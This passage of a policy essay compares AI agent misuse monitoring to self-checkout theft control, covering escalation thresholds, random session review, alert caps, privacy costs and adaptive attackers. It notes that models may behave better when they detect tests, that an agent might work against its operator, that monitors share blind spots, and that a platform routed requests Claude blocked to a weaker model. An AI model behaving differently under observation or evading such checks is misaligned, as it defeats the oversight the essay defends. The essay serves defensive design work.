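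The second half of this step, escalating when someone repeatedly misuses an agent, needs a threshold that honest developers rarely reach. Suppose an honest developer's agent takes 1,000 checked actions in a month and the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, or four on average. Escalating after three blocks in a month would flag 76% of such developers, while escalating after 15 would flag about one in 50,000. Someone who misused the agent in 50 of the 1,000 actions would collect around 45 blocks if the check caught 83% of the misuse, well above either threshold.

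However, false alarms aren't random. A security researcher whose daily work looks like hacking will repeatedly trigger the same alarm for the same innocent reason. Crossing the threshold should therefore prompt a human review of the account, not an automatic ban.

Accounts are also an unreliable way to identify people. One of the hackers in Anthropic's report used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software reach the model, so the account's owner was a victim. Others will open a new account after a ban. When OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, it also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Counting repeats works best against people who don't think of themselves as criminals and have no reason to hide, who seem to be the larger group at self-checkouts.

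Users should not get a second chance when their request could cause severe harm. A thief who sees the self-checkout prompt and pays for the cheese has cost the shop nothing, but if someone trying to make a virus more contagious is told which phrase triggered the filter, they learn how to reword their next request.

### Explain the rules and hide the selection

Students in the card experiment by Protte and Mir Djawadi told the biggest lies far more often to a machine whose checking rules they didn't know. An operator should therefore tell users what it forbids, that software checks every session, that people read some sessions at random, and what happens after a session is flagged. It should not disclose which sessions it will read or the signals and thresholds its software uses.

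Reading a random sample of sessions won't deter many people by itself. If reviewers read 3,000 sessions in a million, someone who misuses an agent in ten sessions has about a 3% chance of having any of them read. Deterrence has to come from software that checks every session, and reviewers can use the random sample to check that software for errors.

One objection is that published rules help people evade them. Anthropic reports that persistent attackers test its safeguards continuously, so they are already learning where the limits are through their own effort. Publishing a check's threshold would save them nearly all of that work, but publishing its purpose saves them very little. Another objection is that heavy monitoring can breed resentment. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite a study of a ride-hailing platform in which tighter algorithmic control was associated with more driver misbehaviour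 towards passengers. Students in a laboratory, who had no boss and did not rely on the work to pay rent, would not have shown that effect.

Unpredictable selection matters for the agents too, because models can sometimes tell a test from real work and may behave better in the test. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its risk assessment and concedes that it may be more common than the company believes. An operator should therefore review ordinary sessions after they end, so that nothing in them could have signalled an inspection.

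### Limit the alerts, not just the agents

Self-checkout supervisors struggle when they oversee too many machines, though the number of machines is only a crude measure of their workload. For AI agents, the better limit is the number of alerts each person receives per day, set low enough that they have time to read each one.

Fifty alerts a day per investigator is a reasonable first guess. The only evidence for a particular number is Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, in which testers caught far fewer after 50 prompts than at the start of a session. The testers were doing coding work and answering prompts on the side, so full-time investigators may stay accurate for longer.

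If each reviewer is limited to 50 alerts a day, an operator with 10,000 daily alerts needs 200 reviewers. Few operators will hire that many, so the practical way to meet the limit is to send people fewer alerts. In its widened search for break-ins, Anthropic first looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed only the 2% of transcripts with such signs to Claude. If a second classifier cleared three quarters of the 10,000 alerts, 50 reviewers could handle the rest. Filtering would miss some real cases, but the random sample would give a rough estimate of how many.

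A model that monitors another model from the same company may overlook the same things. Human reviewers don't fully solve this, since the testers in the planted-command experiment tended to miss the same commands as auto mode. Rein adds that if an agent might be working against its operator, everything it writes is untrusted input, and the systems that record and display its actions need the same protection as any other critical security system. Reviewers should therefore see what the servers recorded, not just the agent's own summary of its work. The operator should also add a few planted cases to their queue to check whether they are still paying attention.

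### What it costs in privacy

Anyone who reads a full session sees what the user told a machine in the belief that nobody was listening. If the machine is an agent, the session may also include emails and files belonging to people who never agreed to be monitored.

Sampling sessions for human review reduces each user's privacy more when the operator is small. If an operator has a million sessions a month and reads 3,000 of them, it reads 0.3%. Someone who uses the agent once a day then has a 67% chance that a stranger reads at least one of their sessions within a year. With a billion sessions a month, reading 3,000 gives that person about one chance in 900. Large AI companies can thus measure misuse with very little loss of privacy for each user, but a small firm with its own agent can't. Small operators could pool their samples through a trusted reviewer, or sample less often and accept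 a less precise estimate.

Software such as Clio can make monitoring less intrusive, since no person reads the original conversations. But it protects people's privacy by dropping groups that are too small, so it is likely to miss rare, severe acts. Bulk analysis suits frequent, minor misuse. For other misuse, a person has to read the records, and the best protection is a rule about who may read them, for what reason, and how long the company keeps them. An operator that promises business customers not to store their data has to run its checks during the session, because it will have no records to sample afterwards.

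### Attackers who adapt

Shops expect thieves to find ways around better cameras, and some people who misuse AI already adapt faster. Constantin describes a Russian-speaking spy who used AI to check whether security products had flagged his malware.

A drop in flags is hard to interpret, because people may have stopped misusing the agents or learned to evade the detection software. A random sample of sessions can distinguish the two. Reviewers will find less misuse among the unflagged sessions if misuse has fallen, and as much as before or more if attackers have adapted. An operator therefore has to keep sampling after flags drop, even though a manager will want to cut the budget for it then.

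Operators can also test their defences by attacking them before others do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that searches for ways past its biological weapons filters. The goal was for the system to match the combined findings of the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses. Anthropic compared the system with the outsiders on bounties that ran from April to September 2026 and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic designed and judged this test itself, and outsiders who work for a reward may not try as hard as a government would. Outside evaluators could check such results. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish measures of how well it oversees its agents and to let evaluators from several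 organisations verify them.

No operator can monitor what happens on another operator's system. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes researchers on a state-backed grant who wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, so that it would spread more easily or evade immune defences. Claude blocked the most sensitive requests, and the platform the researchers were using sent those requests to a rival model with weaker safeguards. A shop that drives its thieves to the shop next door at least reduces its own losses, but any harm from an altered virus would fall on the same people whichever model helped. A warning from one company to the other would have helped more than a better filter at either.
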